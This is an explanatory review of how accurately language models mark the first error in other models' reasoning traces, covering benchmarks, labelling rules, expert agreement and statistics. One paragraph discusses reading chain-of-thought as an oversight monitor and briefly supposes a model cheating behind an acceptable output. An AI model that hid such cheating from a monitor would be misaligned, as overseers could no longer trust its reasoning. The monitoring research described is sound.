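# How reliable language models are at marking errors in other models' reasoning

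## What it means to find the first error in a model's reasoning

A language model usually writes out its reasoning on a hard problem before it answers. This helps it get the answer right and leaves a record that others can check. Checking is slow for people. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems step by step, and each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. Researchers therefore give much of this work to a second language model, which marks the earliest wrong step in the first model's reasoning. The second model also makes mistakes, and much now depends on its marks.

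Terms vary from paper to paper, so this section defines the ones used here. A *trace* is the written reasoning that a model produces for one problem, and a *step* is one numbered part or paragraph of it. The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model that wrote the trace; many papers call it the generator or solver. The *annotator* is the model that reads the trace and labels its errors; papers also call it a judge, critic, verifier or monitor. A *process label* is a verdict on a step, and an *outcome label* is a verdict on the final answer. A *reference label* is the verdict, usually from human experts, that researchers score the annotator against. A trace is *clean* if it has no wrong steps.

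### What people use the labels for

One use of marking errors is to measure how often a model reasons badly, and in what way. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,260 traces from five models and used Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether the reasoning steps in the mathematics and science traces were logically correct. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) reports a similar exercise on models that diagnose faults in cloud systems. GPT-5 annotated 3,073 of 19,200 traces, and two of the authors reviewed 30 of the annotated traces by hand. That sample is too small to estimate precisely how often the reviewers would disagree with GPT-5. If they had disagreed on three of the 30 traces, the true rate of disagreement could have been anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

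Process labels also serve as training data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, then used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which predicts whether each step is correct. When this model chose among many solutions to each problem, its choice was right on 78.2% of the test problems, and it beat a reward model trained only on whole-solution outcomes. Human labels on that scale are expensive, so a model that can supply them is attractive. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a proof-writing model with a verifier that looks for faults in its proofs.

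The remaining use is monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposed reading models' written reasoning as one layer in the oversight of AI systems. This is possible because today's models reason in natural language, but *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that a change in training or architecture could end that. Real misbehaviour is rare and hard to study on demand, so *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary errors on hard physics questions as a stand-in. If a trace reaches the right answer by a faulty argument, nobody can see the fault from the answer alone, just as nobody can see from an acceptable output that a model cheated to produce it.

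### The task

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defined the task in a form that later benchmarks have adopted. It contains 3,400 traces on mathematics problems, in which human experts marked the first error. The annotator receives a problem *P* and a solution *S* = {s0, s1, ..., s(n−1)}, and must output a whole number *i* from −1 to *n* − 1. If *i* is −1, every step is correct; otherwise, the earliest error is at step s*i*. Steps are numbered from zero, so "step 2" is the third paragraph.

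Researchers define errors differently. Zheng and colleagues list mathematical slips, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications that affect the validity of the solution, and they leave other cases to the experts' judgement. Yeadon and colleagues count only false assertions. They don't count a plausible claim as an error merely because it lacks a proof, but they do count a false remark, even if the model that made it later corrects it. The same trace can therefore be free of errors under one set of rules and faulty under another, so error rates from different benchmarks are comparable only with care.

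One item in ProcessBench, "math-22", shows the task at its simplest. The problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote five steps:

| Step | What the policy wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | True |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | True |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | False |
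| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | True taken alone |
| 4 | Therefore *n* = 28 | False, though it follows from steps 2 and 3 |

The policy dropped the minus sign from the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. In fact, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. With the valid identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), it would have reached the correct answer, 152. The reference label is 2. In a critique of this trace printed by Zheng and colleagues, another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, tested the policy's faulty identity on 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and returned 2.

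### Why the first error

Steps 3 and 4 show why benchmarks usually ask for only the first error. The equation in step 3 is true, but it carries forward a quantity that should never have appeared. Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of such steps as ambiguous, since a derivation can follow every rule of algebra and still operate on a wrong value. Pandit and colleagues count any step that rests on an earlier mistake as incorrect, as in a strictly marked competition. Under that rule, steps 3 and 4 are both wrong, while a grader who judges each step alone would accept step 3. Graders using either approach would name step 2 as the first error, because there is no earlier mistake for it to carry forward.

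Lightman and colleagues also had practical reasons for supervising their reward model only up to the first incorrect step. This kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because the two kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and the process label adds only the location of the mistake in an incorrect one. It also limited the labeling work, since without a final answer to look up, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway.

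The first error is not necessarily the one that makes the final answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their labellers an example in which a trace misreads a height *R* as 2*R* at step 2 and separately uses a wrong displacement at step 7, which determines the numerical result. The correct label is step 2, the first error. They chose this rule because naming the step most responsible for the outcome requires a second, less reliable judgement. In long traces by reasoning models, the first error and the decisive one can be far apart because these models try things out and backtrack. Lee and colleagues found that only 14.4% of the erroneous steps in such traces led to a wrong final answer, and that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer (an annotator judged the steps, so its mistakes affect these figures). The first error is also not always the first step that looks wrong. *The Error You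 See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of the task, because a false step can read smoothly and the contradiction it causes may appear only several steps later. An annotator that stops at the first suspicious line will then mark the wrong step.

### Why the final answer is not enough

Comparing final answers with an answer key takes much less work than checking the reasoning, but it misses errors in traces that reach the correct answer. A wrong answer nearly always means a wrong step. In fewer than 1% of the ProcessBench traces with a wrong answer, the experts found no error, and Zheng and colleagues discarded those traces. A correct answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning, especially on harder problems. Among traces with a *correct* final answer, the experts found an error in 7 of 200 (3.5%) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The share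 was 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench, and 51.8% (259 of 500) on Omni-MATH, which also has olympiad-level problems.

Those traces came from twelve open Qwen and Llama models that are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the problem persists. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 traces by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. Most of these errors did not affect the conclusion. In eight traces, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not change the requested result. Only two traces had no valid argument for their answer. Which count matters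 depends on whether the reader wants to know how often frontier models reach right answers by luck (two traces) or how often their reasoning contains any error (24).

In training, outcome labels give a policy or reward model credit for bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* notes that models trained on final-answer rewards still often write invalid proofs. In evaluation, final answers also no longer separate the best models. On the engineering problems of *EngTrace* (2025), the five strongest models all score between 0.94 and 0.98 on final answers, even on the advanced problems. Proofs also have no short final answer to compare.

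Process labels do not catch every flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, estimated that between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers, depending on the model, came from invalid shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tried nearby primes until the product matched. Every line of such a solution can be true, in which case an annotator is correct to return −1, meaning no error, even though the solution lacks the derivation that the problem was meant to test.

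### Detection and localisation

An annotator judges whether a trace contains an error and, if so, which step has the first one. *Detection* means getting the first judgement right, and *localisation* means naming the exact step. Three rates measure an annotator's performance. In all of them, the positive case is an erroneous trace, and flagging a trace means returning anything other than −1.

- Sensitivity = erroneous traces that the annotator flags ÷ all erroneous traces
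- Specificity = clean traces that it leaves unflagged ÷ all clean traces
- Exact localisation = erroneous traces where it names the right step ÷ all erroneous traces

Sensitivity means little without specificity. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest sensitivity of the eight annotators tested (0.972) but a specificity of 0.078, because it flagged nearly everything.

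Exact localisation can never exceed sensitivity, and it can be much lower. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 200 traces in *Hard2Verify*. The model labelled each step correct or incorrect, and the first step it labelled incorrect counts as its answer. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Pandit and colleagues published.

| Traces | What the annotator did | Number |
|---|---|---|
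| 158 erroneous | Flagged, right step | 81 |
| | Flagged, wrong step | 62 |
| | Not flagged | 15 |
| 42 clean | Not flagged | 34 |
| | Flagged | 8 |

The model seems good at detecting faulty traces, with a sensitivity of 143/158 (90.5%) and a specificity of 34/42 (81.0%). But it named the right step in only 81 of the 158 erroneous traces (51.3%) and flagged the wrong step in another 62. Similar gaps appear with other annotators and outside mathematics. The eight annotators of Yeadon and colleagues, who worked without the answer key, averaged 0.619 for sensitivity and 0.261 for exact localisation. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use software tools, the best annotator labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. Poor localisation is acceptable for counting faulty traces, but a reward model trained on the 62 misplaced flags would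 learn to penalise the wrong steps.

Papers differ on which case they count as positive, so readers need to match up their terms before comparing results. Pandit and colleagues take a *correct* solution as positive, so their true negative rate for whole solutions is what is here called sensitivity, and their true positive rate is specificity. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) defines the two rates in the same way. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also uses the *Hard2Verify* traces but takes a faulty proof as positive, so its "recall" corresponds to "true negative rate" in the other two. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues report an accuracy on erroneous traces. The task is to output the index of the first error, so this accuracy measures localisation, and reading it as sensitivity underrates the annotator as a detector. Their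 F1 score is the harmonic mean of this accuracy and the accuracy on clean traces, not the usual mean of precision and recall.

Anyone relying on an annotator's labels needs to know how accurately it detects and locates errors in traces like the ones at hand, and whether its mistakes depend on which model wrote them. An annotator that shares the policy's false belief about cos(180° − θ) will pass step 2 of math-22, even if its average score on other models' traces is good. Users of the labels also need to know how to adjust the estimates and training signals built on them. For example, if a policy errs in 10% of its traces, an annotator with the sensitivity and specificity in the table will flag about 26 of every 100 traces, 9 correctly and 17 wrongly.

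## Making reference labels and measuring agreement with them

Researchers compute an annotator's sensitivity, specificity and localisation by comparing its output with reference labels, so errors in the labels cause errors in all three rates. People assign these labels by following a written guide. Competent mathematicians can disagree about where a proof first goes wrong, and much of the guide is meant to settle such disagreements in advance.

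### What a labelling guide has to settle

The choice with the largest effect is whether to mark the first false step or the first step that caused the failure. Most benchmarks for mathematics and physics mark the first false step. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marks the step that caused the failure in failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Its annotators looked for the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success, if all earlier steps stayed the same and all later steps were done properly. In one run, an agent had to change an airline booking on a budget of $200. At step 9 it ignored the hours when the customer wanted to fly, and at step 13 it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, which the airline's rules forbid,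 and it never recovered. The annotators marked step 25, but they would have marked step 9 if asked for the first false step.

The two rules often give different labels, because most errors do no lasting damage. Annotators working with Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run, and marked only one per run as critical. The agent later repaired 205 of the other 331 (61.9%), and another 22 remained but had no effect. Harmless errors were more common in the mathematics and science traces of Lee and colleagues, where about four in five erroneous steps went unused and a further 6.0% served as premises for an answer that was still correct. In a long trace, the first false step will therefore often be harmless. Labelling it is acceptable for measuring how carefully a model reasons, but less useful for finding out why it failed. Marking the critical error instead requires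 a less reliable judgement about causes, which Yeadon and colleagues chose to avoid.

Reasoning models also try out ideas and drop them. Yeadon and colleagues allow a trace to propose an approach, test it and give it up, but they count any false claim made along the way as an error. For example, trying conservation of energy and then abandoning it is an error only if the trace applied it wrongly. They count another trace as erroneous because the model stated that a quantum channel had a rank of one, even though it worked out several steps later that the rank was *d* and finished with the right bound. In their pilot study, the treatment of exploration caused the most disagreement.

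Some false statements are deliberate. A proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that the writer means to refute, and Lee and colleagues counted 161 of these in their traces, along with 2,514 passages in which a model assumed one case after another. An annotator that marks such an assumption as the first error has misread the argument. A model's own retractions are also a poor guide to where its errors are, because 64% of the statements that a trace later explicitly corrected had been right, according to the model that judged the steps.

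Guides also differ on true statements that lack support. Yeadon and colleagues accept them, while Pandit and colleagues are the strictest. Under the Pandit guide, annotators give no credit for "X follows from Y" if Y lacks support, and if a proof handles a second case "by a similar argument", they must check that the argument carries over. A missing case poses a further problem because there is no line of text to mark. Annotators using this guide mark the last step if the whole proof omits a case, or the step that states an intermediate result if that result omits one. For example, a proof about all real numbers might split into positive and negative numbers but consider only positive integers in the positive case. The annotator would then mark the step that concludes the positive case. A model that marks the step where that case begins will be scored as wrong, even though it found the gap.

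If annotators label every step, they also need a rule for the steps after the first error. Pandit and colleagues use a strict rule that rejects everything built on an earlier mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, uses a narrower rule, under which a later step is wrong only if it uses the earlier error as an essential premise, and right if it corrects, contradicts or abandons the error. The choice of rule changes the share of steps labelled wrong. Under the strict rule, 780 of the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify (42%) are wrong, although only 158 solutions contain an error. If only the first error in each solution counted, the share would be 8.5%.

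All these rules require reasoning that is divided into steps, but models do not divide their writing consistently. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions had many short fragments and others a few long paragraphs. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide the text again without changing its content. It altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they removed the solutions whose final answer had changed. The resulting traces average between five and nine steps. Yeadon and colleagues instead told the policies to number their own steps, with one logical operation per step. Lee and colleagues sometimes divided even single sentences, and QwQ-32B's traces on competition problems averaged 456 units. A random guess at an error's location is right one time in seven on a seven-step trace and one time in 456 on a 456-unit trace, so a localisation rate means little without the number of steps.

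### How three sets of labels were made

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who had to pass an examination before they started. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so they also received the reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same label. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total.

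Letting annotators discuss their disagreements keeps more of the material. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, also starts with three annotators. When they disagree, each one sees the others' labels and reasons and may revise, for up to two rounds. This procedure discarded about 15% of the material. The lower rate does not mean that the labels are better, because two votes out of three are enough to accept a label, and annotators who have read each other's arguments no longer give independent opinions.

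The labels in Hard2Verify took much more work per item. Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each of the 200 solutions went through one round of grading and three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours in all. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

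The physics traces of Yeadon and colleagues have the most fully documented labels of the three. Starting from the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers kept those that were text-only, had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. They set nine questions aside for a pilot and dropped others that were ill-posed, which left 79. Two separate arms then labelled the 237 traces on these questions:

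- Physicists with relevant expertise labelled 174 of the traces. There was not enough money or time for the rest.
- Two language models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 attacked it and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the trace on its own, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything.

The lead author combined the two arms and resolved disagreements without seeing which arm had proposed which label. The final set has 130 clean traces and 107 erroneous ones. The 24 erroneous traces that reach a correct answer matter most for monitoring, but their labels are the least secure because the lead author decided 16 of them by adjudication.

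### How often experts agree

| Who labelled what | Same verdict on whether there is an error | Same step |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, pilot: pairs of annotators, 18 traces | 85.9% | 43.4% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, main study: physicists against AI debate | 79.3% | 51.4% (where both named a step) |
| Zheng and colleagues: first three experts, erroneous Omni-MATH traces | | 47.8% (all three) |
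| Qi and colleagues: pairs of annotators, customer-service runs | | 91.2% |
| Qi and colleagues: pairs of annotators, coding runs | | 66.7% |

In the physics traces, people agreed fairly well on whether a trace contained an error, but much less well on where the first error was. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the pilot annotators' agreement on location from 43.4% to 64.3%, so some of the disagreement was between adjacent steps. They also labeled the type of error and the coherence of the argument, but most labels fell into one or two categories, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions.

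Agreement falls as the problems get harder. In ProcessBench, the first three experts all named the same step in 66.7% of the erroneous traces on grade-school problems, 59.4% on MATH, 52.8% on OlympiadBench and 47.8% on Omni-MATH. On clean traces, agreement fell from 95.9% to 80.1%. Agreement is easier to reach on clean traces because "no error" is a single answer, and an expert who overlooks an error also gives it.

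These percentages also overstate how often the experts agreed, because they exclude the solutions that were discarded. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept. Including the 30% that were discarded lowers the figure to about 46%. The coding runs need the same adjustment. Qi and colleagues began with 110 and kept the 86 on which at least two of three annotators chose the same step. No pair agreed on the other 24, so pairwise agreement over all 110 was about 52%. Agreement was much higher on the customer-service runs, at 91.2%, but those runs were shorter (29 steps on average, against 120), and the annotators had a list of the requirements that each run had failed to meet.

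### Statistics for agreement

Percent agreement, written *p*ₒ, is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Some of it is luck, and if nearly all steps are correct, two people who flag steps at random will still agree on most of them. *Cohen's kappa* removes this part:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator flagged steps at their own rate but chose them at random. If one flags a share *a* of the steps and the other a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. *Fleiss' kappa* has the same form but allows more than two annotators, as long as every item has the same number of labels. It averages agreement over all pairs of labels for the same item and computes *p*ₑ from the pooled labels. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed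 disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when labels are missing or the number of annotators varies, and it can count a small difference between labels as less disagreement than a large one.

For yes/no labels, Cohen's kappa suits two annotators, Fleiss' kappa suits a fixed panel, and Krippendorff's alpha suits designs like ProcessBench's, where the number of labels per item varies from three to five.

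A step index fits these statistics less well. They pool the labels of all items, as if "step 3" meant the same thing in every trace, when it is only a position. In long traces this hardly matters, because two people almost never pick the same step by luck. In the coding runs of Qi and colleagues, pairwise agreement is 66.7% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.67. In short traces, luck matters more, and it is better to work out the chance rate one trace at a time. Yeadon and colleagues do this with the score

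(*L* − *L*chance) / (1 − *L*chance)

where *L* is exact localisation and *L*chance is what the annotator would get if it flagged the same traces but picked the step at random. A flagged trace of *n* steps has a 1/*n* chance of a lucky hit. For the eight annotators in that study, mean exact localisation was 0.261 and the chance rate was about 0.08, which gives a score of 0.20. The same formula can be applied to the two labelling arms. Physicists and AI debate named the same step 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% by chance, for a score of 0.43.

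The correction also guards against a common way of making localisation look better, accepting any flag within one step of the label. Accepting these flags raised the eight annotators' average by 0.111 but raised the chance rate by 0.136, and the corrected score stayed at 0.20. Even the corrected score is probably a little too high, because annotators flag early steps more often than late ones and first errors in ProcessBench also cluster near the start. An annotator that always named step 1 could therefore beat a uniform guess without reading anything.

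Kappa also has a weakness, because its value depends on how common errors are. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 individual steps with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. The table shows the results when 1%, 5% or 50% of the steps are wrong, with counts rounded to whole steps.

| | 1% wrong | 5% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged / missed | 7 / 3 | 35 / 15 | 350 / 150 |
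| Correct steps flagged / left alone | 30 / 960 | 29 / 921 | 15 / 485 |
| Percent agreement with the reference | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.835 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 55% | 96% |

In the middle column, the annotator flags 64 steps and the reference 50, so *p*ₑ = 0.064 × 0.05 + 0.936 × 0.95 = 0.892, and κ = (0.956 − 0.892) / (1 − 0.892) = 0.59. At 50%, *p*ₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.67. The annotator is equally good in all three columns, yet its percent agreement falls from left to right while its kappa rises. An annotator that never flagged anything would reach 0.95 agreement in the middle column, with a kappa of zero. Two papers' kappas are therefore comparable only if errors are about equally common in their data, and a labelling rule alone can change how common errors are, as with the 42% and 8.5% in Hard2Verify. Sensitivity and specificity do not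 depend on prevalence in this way. If a paper reports both, along with the share of wrong steps, readers can calculate everything else in the table.

### Errors in the reference labels

Experts make mistakes for different reasons, and adding more experts helps with only some of them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a human label into three parts:

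error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the annotator + noise of the moment

Labeling errors can come from an annotator's tendencies, such as expertise and strictness, from momentary noise, such as tiredness and distraction, or from the difficulty of the item. Taking the majority label from several people reduces errors from the first two sources, but not from difficulty, because everyone faces the same item. If three experts label a trace and a false lemma fools all of them, they will agree that the trace is clean.

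The reference solutions that experts receive can also mislead them. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions closely and judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective in 16. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept. They also warn that knowing the right answer may make people less likely to notice a subtle error in a trace that reaches it.

Mistakes in the reference labels lower an annotator's measured accuracy if they are unrelated to the annotator's own mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces contain an error, and experts find all 50 but also wrongly flag 2% of the clean traces (19). The reference then has 69 traces labelled erroneous. A perfect annotator would flag only 50 of them, for a measured sensitivity of 72%. Similarly, if the reference has the right step in 80% of the erroneous traces, a perfect annotator would score 80% on localisation.

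Discarding disputed items has the opposite effect. Suppose experts disagree on 30% of items, and an annotator is right on 50% of those and 80% of the others. Its true accuracy is 71%, but the published benchmark will show 80%. In practice, some disputed items may have no single right label, which can make the true accuracy hard to define. The physics traces show a similar gap. The eight annotators' mean exact localisation was 0.382 on the 19 traces where the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all named the same step, compared with 0.261 on all 107 erroneous traces. Part of this gap may come from cleaner labels and the rest from easier errors, but these data are not enough to separate the two.

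If a model helped to make the labels, the reference will favour models that resemble it. Suppose experts are unsure about a fifth of the traces and accept a model's suggestion on all of them. A similar model will later match the reference on that whole fifth. An equally skilled but independent model that matches it on only half of those traces will score ten percentage points lower. Yeadon and colleagues excluded the two debating models from the group they tested. But the lead author also consulted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 while resolving disputes, and accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three traces. Fable 5 was later one of the annotators tested, but leaving it out did not change the study's main conclusions.

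Qi and colleagues' annotators saw suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 before choosing a label, and Qi and colleagues then tested the same three models. In the customer-service runs, Gemini's suggestions matched the final labels most often (76.8%), followed by Claude's and GPT's, and the models ranked in the same order in the test. The suggestions could have swayed the annotators, or Gemini could have been better at the task. The coding runs do not fit the first explanation, because GPT's suggestions matched the labels most often there but GPT scored lowest in the test. To settle the question, some annotators would have to label the same runs without seeing suggestions.

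### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

Human labels are expensive, so researchers may check one model's labels against another's instead. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label reasoning steps by type, such as "verification" or "definition recall". To test its reliability, they had it label the same 1,000 steps five times. Fleiss' kappa between the five runs was 0.780. Cohen's kappa was 0.601 with a larger model, GPT-4o, and 0.457 and 0.392 with two open models. They concluded that GPT-4o-mini is a reliable annotator, although this comparison included no human labels.

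The figures show that the model is consistent, but a consistent model can still repeat the same mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 traces contain errors, and two models flag the same 100 of those 200 and nothing else. They agree on every trace and have a kappa of 1, but each misses half of the erroneous traces. Repeated runs of one model average out random variation but not the model's systematic biases. Adding a second model helps only to the extent that its biases differ from the first model's, and models trained on similar data may share many biases.

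Belkhiter and colleagues' second argument is that small classifiers learned to predict GPT-4o-mini's labels from the text of the steps, but failed when the labels were shuffled at random. This shows that the labels aren't arbitrary, but not that they are correct, since a classifier can also learn a systematic mistake. That may not matter much for step types, because the categories are a convention and mainly need to be used consistently. It matters more when the labels mark errors, because whether a step is false doesn't depend on convention.

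Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two annotators give different yes/no labels to 20% of the traces, one of them is wrong on each of those traces, so their average error rate is at least 10%. High agreement doesn't show that their error rate is low, because both can be wrong on the same trace. Some methods estimate accuracy without reference labels, but they require assumptions about how the annotators' errors are related.

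### Deciding whether a model may replace a human

Even a good expert does not always match the reference labels, so it would be unfair to require a model to do so. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare the model with individual experts instead. Their test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one expert aside. For each item, compute the share of the remaining experts who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the expert who was set aside.
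2. Let ρ(model) be the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the expert's, and ρ(expert) the proportion on which the expert's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether ρ(model) is greater than ρ(expert) − ε. The margin ε reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat with each expert set aside in turn, and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

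Suppose three experts and a model label 100 traces with the first wrong step. With expert A set aside, the model and A tie on 70 traces, the model does better on 16 and A does better on 14. Then ρ(model) is 0.86 and ρ(expert) is 0.84. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.055, so chance alone could easily produce it. With ε = 0.1, the test statistic is (0.02 + 0.1) / 0.055 = 2.2, and the *p*-value is about 0.016. If the comparisons with B and C come out the same way, all three remain significant after the correction and the model passes. This result depends on the margin ε, so anyone who reports a pass should also report ε.

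When errors are rare, the margin can let a model pass without finding any of them. Suppose five of 100 traces contain errors, three experts label every trace correctly, and a model always answers "no error". The model ties with each expert on 95 traces and loses on five. With ε = 0.1, the statistic is (−0.05 + 0.1) / 0.022 = 2.3, and the model passes against all three experts. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for imbalanced labels. A simpler precaution is to run the test on a set in which about half the traces contain errors, and to report sensitivity with the result.

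Another limitation is that the same people have to label every item, which is often impossible with long traces because one expert can manage only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10% in at least about 95% of the samples. For instance, when human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

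Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). When Omar and colleagues used the best of several prompts for each model, 95 combinations passed (47.3%), though choosing a prompt by its results on the test items makes a lucky pass more likely. They recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the experts agree too little for a model to match them.

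Both tests use the experts' shared judgement as the standard. This makes sense for judgements like essay quality, where nothing else defines the right label, but an error in a proof exists whether or not the experts notice it. A model loses points in either test for catching a mistake that all three experts missed, but not for overlooking it. For marking first errors, passing is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can serve as one member of an expert panel, but not that it can catch errors the whole panel would miss.

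## How accurately current models find the first error

An annotator's accuracy depends heavily on what it reads. In grade-school and competition mathematics, good annotators name the exact step for about 85% of first errors. In faulty Olympiad proofs, GPT-5 located 63% of them. On hard physics questions, eight annotators averaged 26%, and in long coding runs, seven recent models found the decisive mistake 7% to 17% of the time. These percentages don't measure how often an annotator flags traces that have no errors. Some models also look competent only because they give nearly the same verdict every time.

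### Simple puzzles

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested annotators on puzzles that need no expertise. Their benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 traces by the Google model PaLM 2 on five tasks. In one trace, the model has to put *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity* in alphabetical order. It compares the first letters correctly and puts *phone* before *ponderosa*, but in the fourth step its order leaves out *hypochlorite*. The annotator has to identify that step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were.

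An annotator scores a point for correctly identifying the step with the first mistake, or for correctly saying that a trace has none. When GPT-4 read each whole trace and answered directly, it scored between 17.1% and 62.3%, depending on the task. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including OpenAI's o3.

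| Task | Average steps | Clean traces | GPT-4 (2023) | o3 (2026 retest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 20.7% | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 13.3% | 62.3% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 82.7% |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 11.3% | 35.0% | 64.3% |
| Closing brackets in order | 24.5 | 7.9% | 17.1% | 88.7% |

The third column, calculated from the counts that Tyen and colleagues give, is also the score an annotator would get by always answering "no error". GPT-3.5-Turbo got exactly that score on word sorting (11.3%) and logical deduction (2.0%), and came within a percentage point of it on arithmetic and brackets. It was probably answering "no error" for almost every trace, in which case its scores mostly reflect how many traces in the benchmark have no errors.

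Much of the progress since then seems to come from training models to reason at length before they answer. von Recum and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-30B, one with this training and one without. The reasoning version scored 50.8% on word sorting, compared with 2.8% for the other version. The scores were 38.1% and 15.2% on brackets, and 76.8% and 57.2% on logical deduction. On the two tasks with traces of about five steps, the versions were less than one point apart, so extended reasoning helped most where the model had more steps to check. o3 still got about a third of the word-sorting traces wrong, although the task requires only knowing the alphabet and keeping track of a list.

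### School and competition mathematics

ProcessBench uses harder problems and reports an F1 score for each of its four sources of problems. If *a* is the share of erroneous traces in which the annotator names the right step, and *b* is the share of clean traces that it passes, then

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

On Omni-MATH, the hardest source, GPT-4o had *a* = 45.2% and *b* = 65.6%, for an F1 of 53.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of *a* and *b*, so it cannot exceed twice the smaller one. An annotator that is very good on clean traces but almost always wrong on erroneous ones therefore scores near zero.

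In the first results, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 over the four sources and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9. Every annotator scored lower on harder problems. GPT-4o's score fell from 79.2 on grade-school problems to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini's fell only from 93.2 to 82.4.

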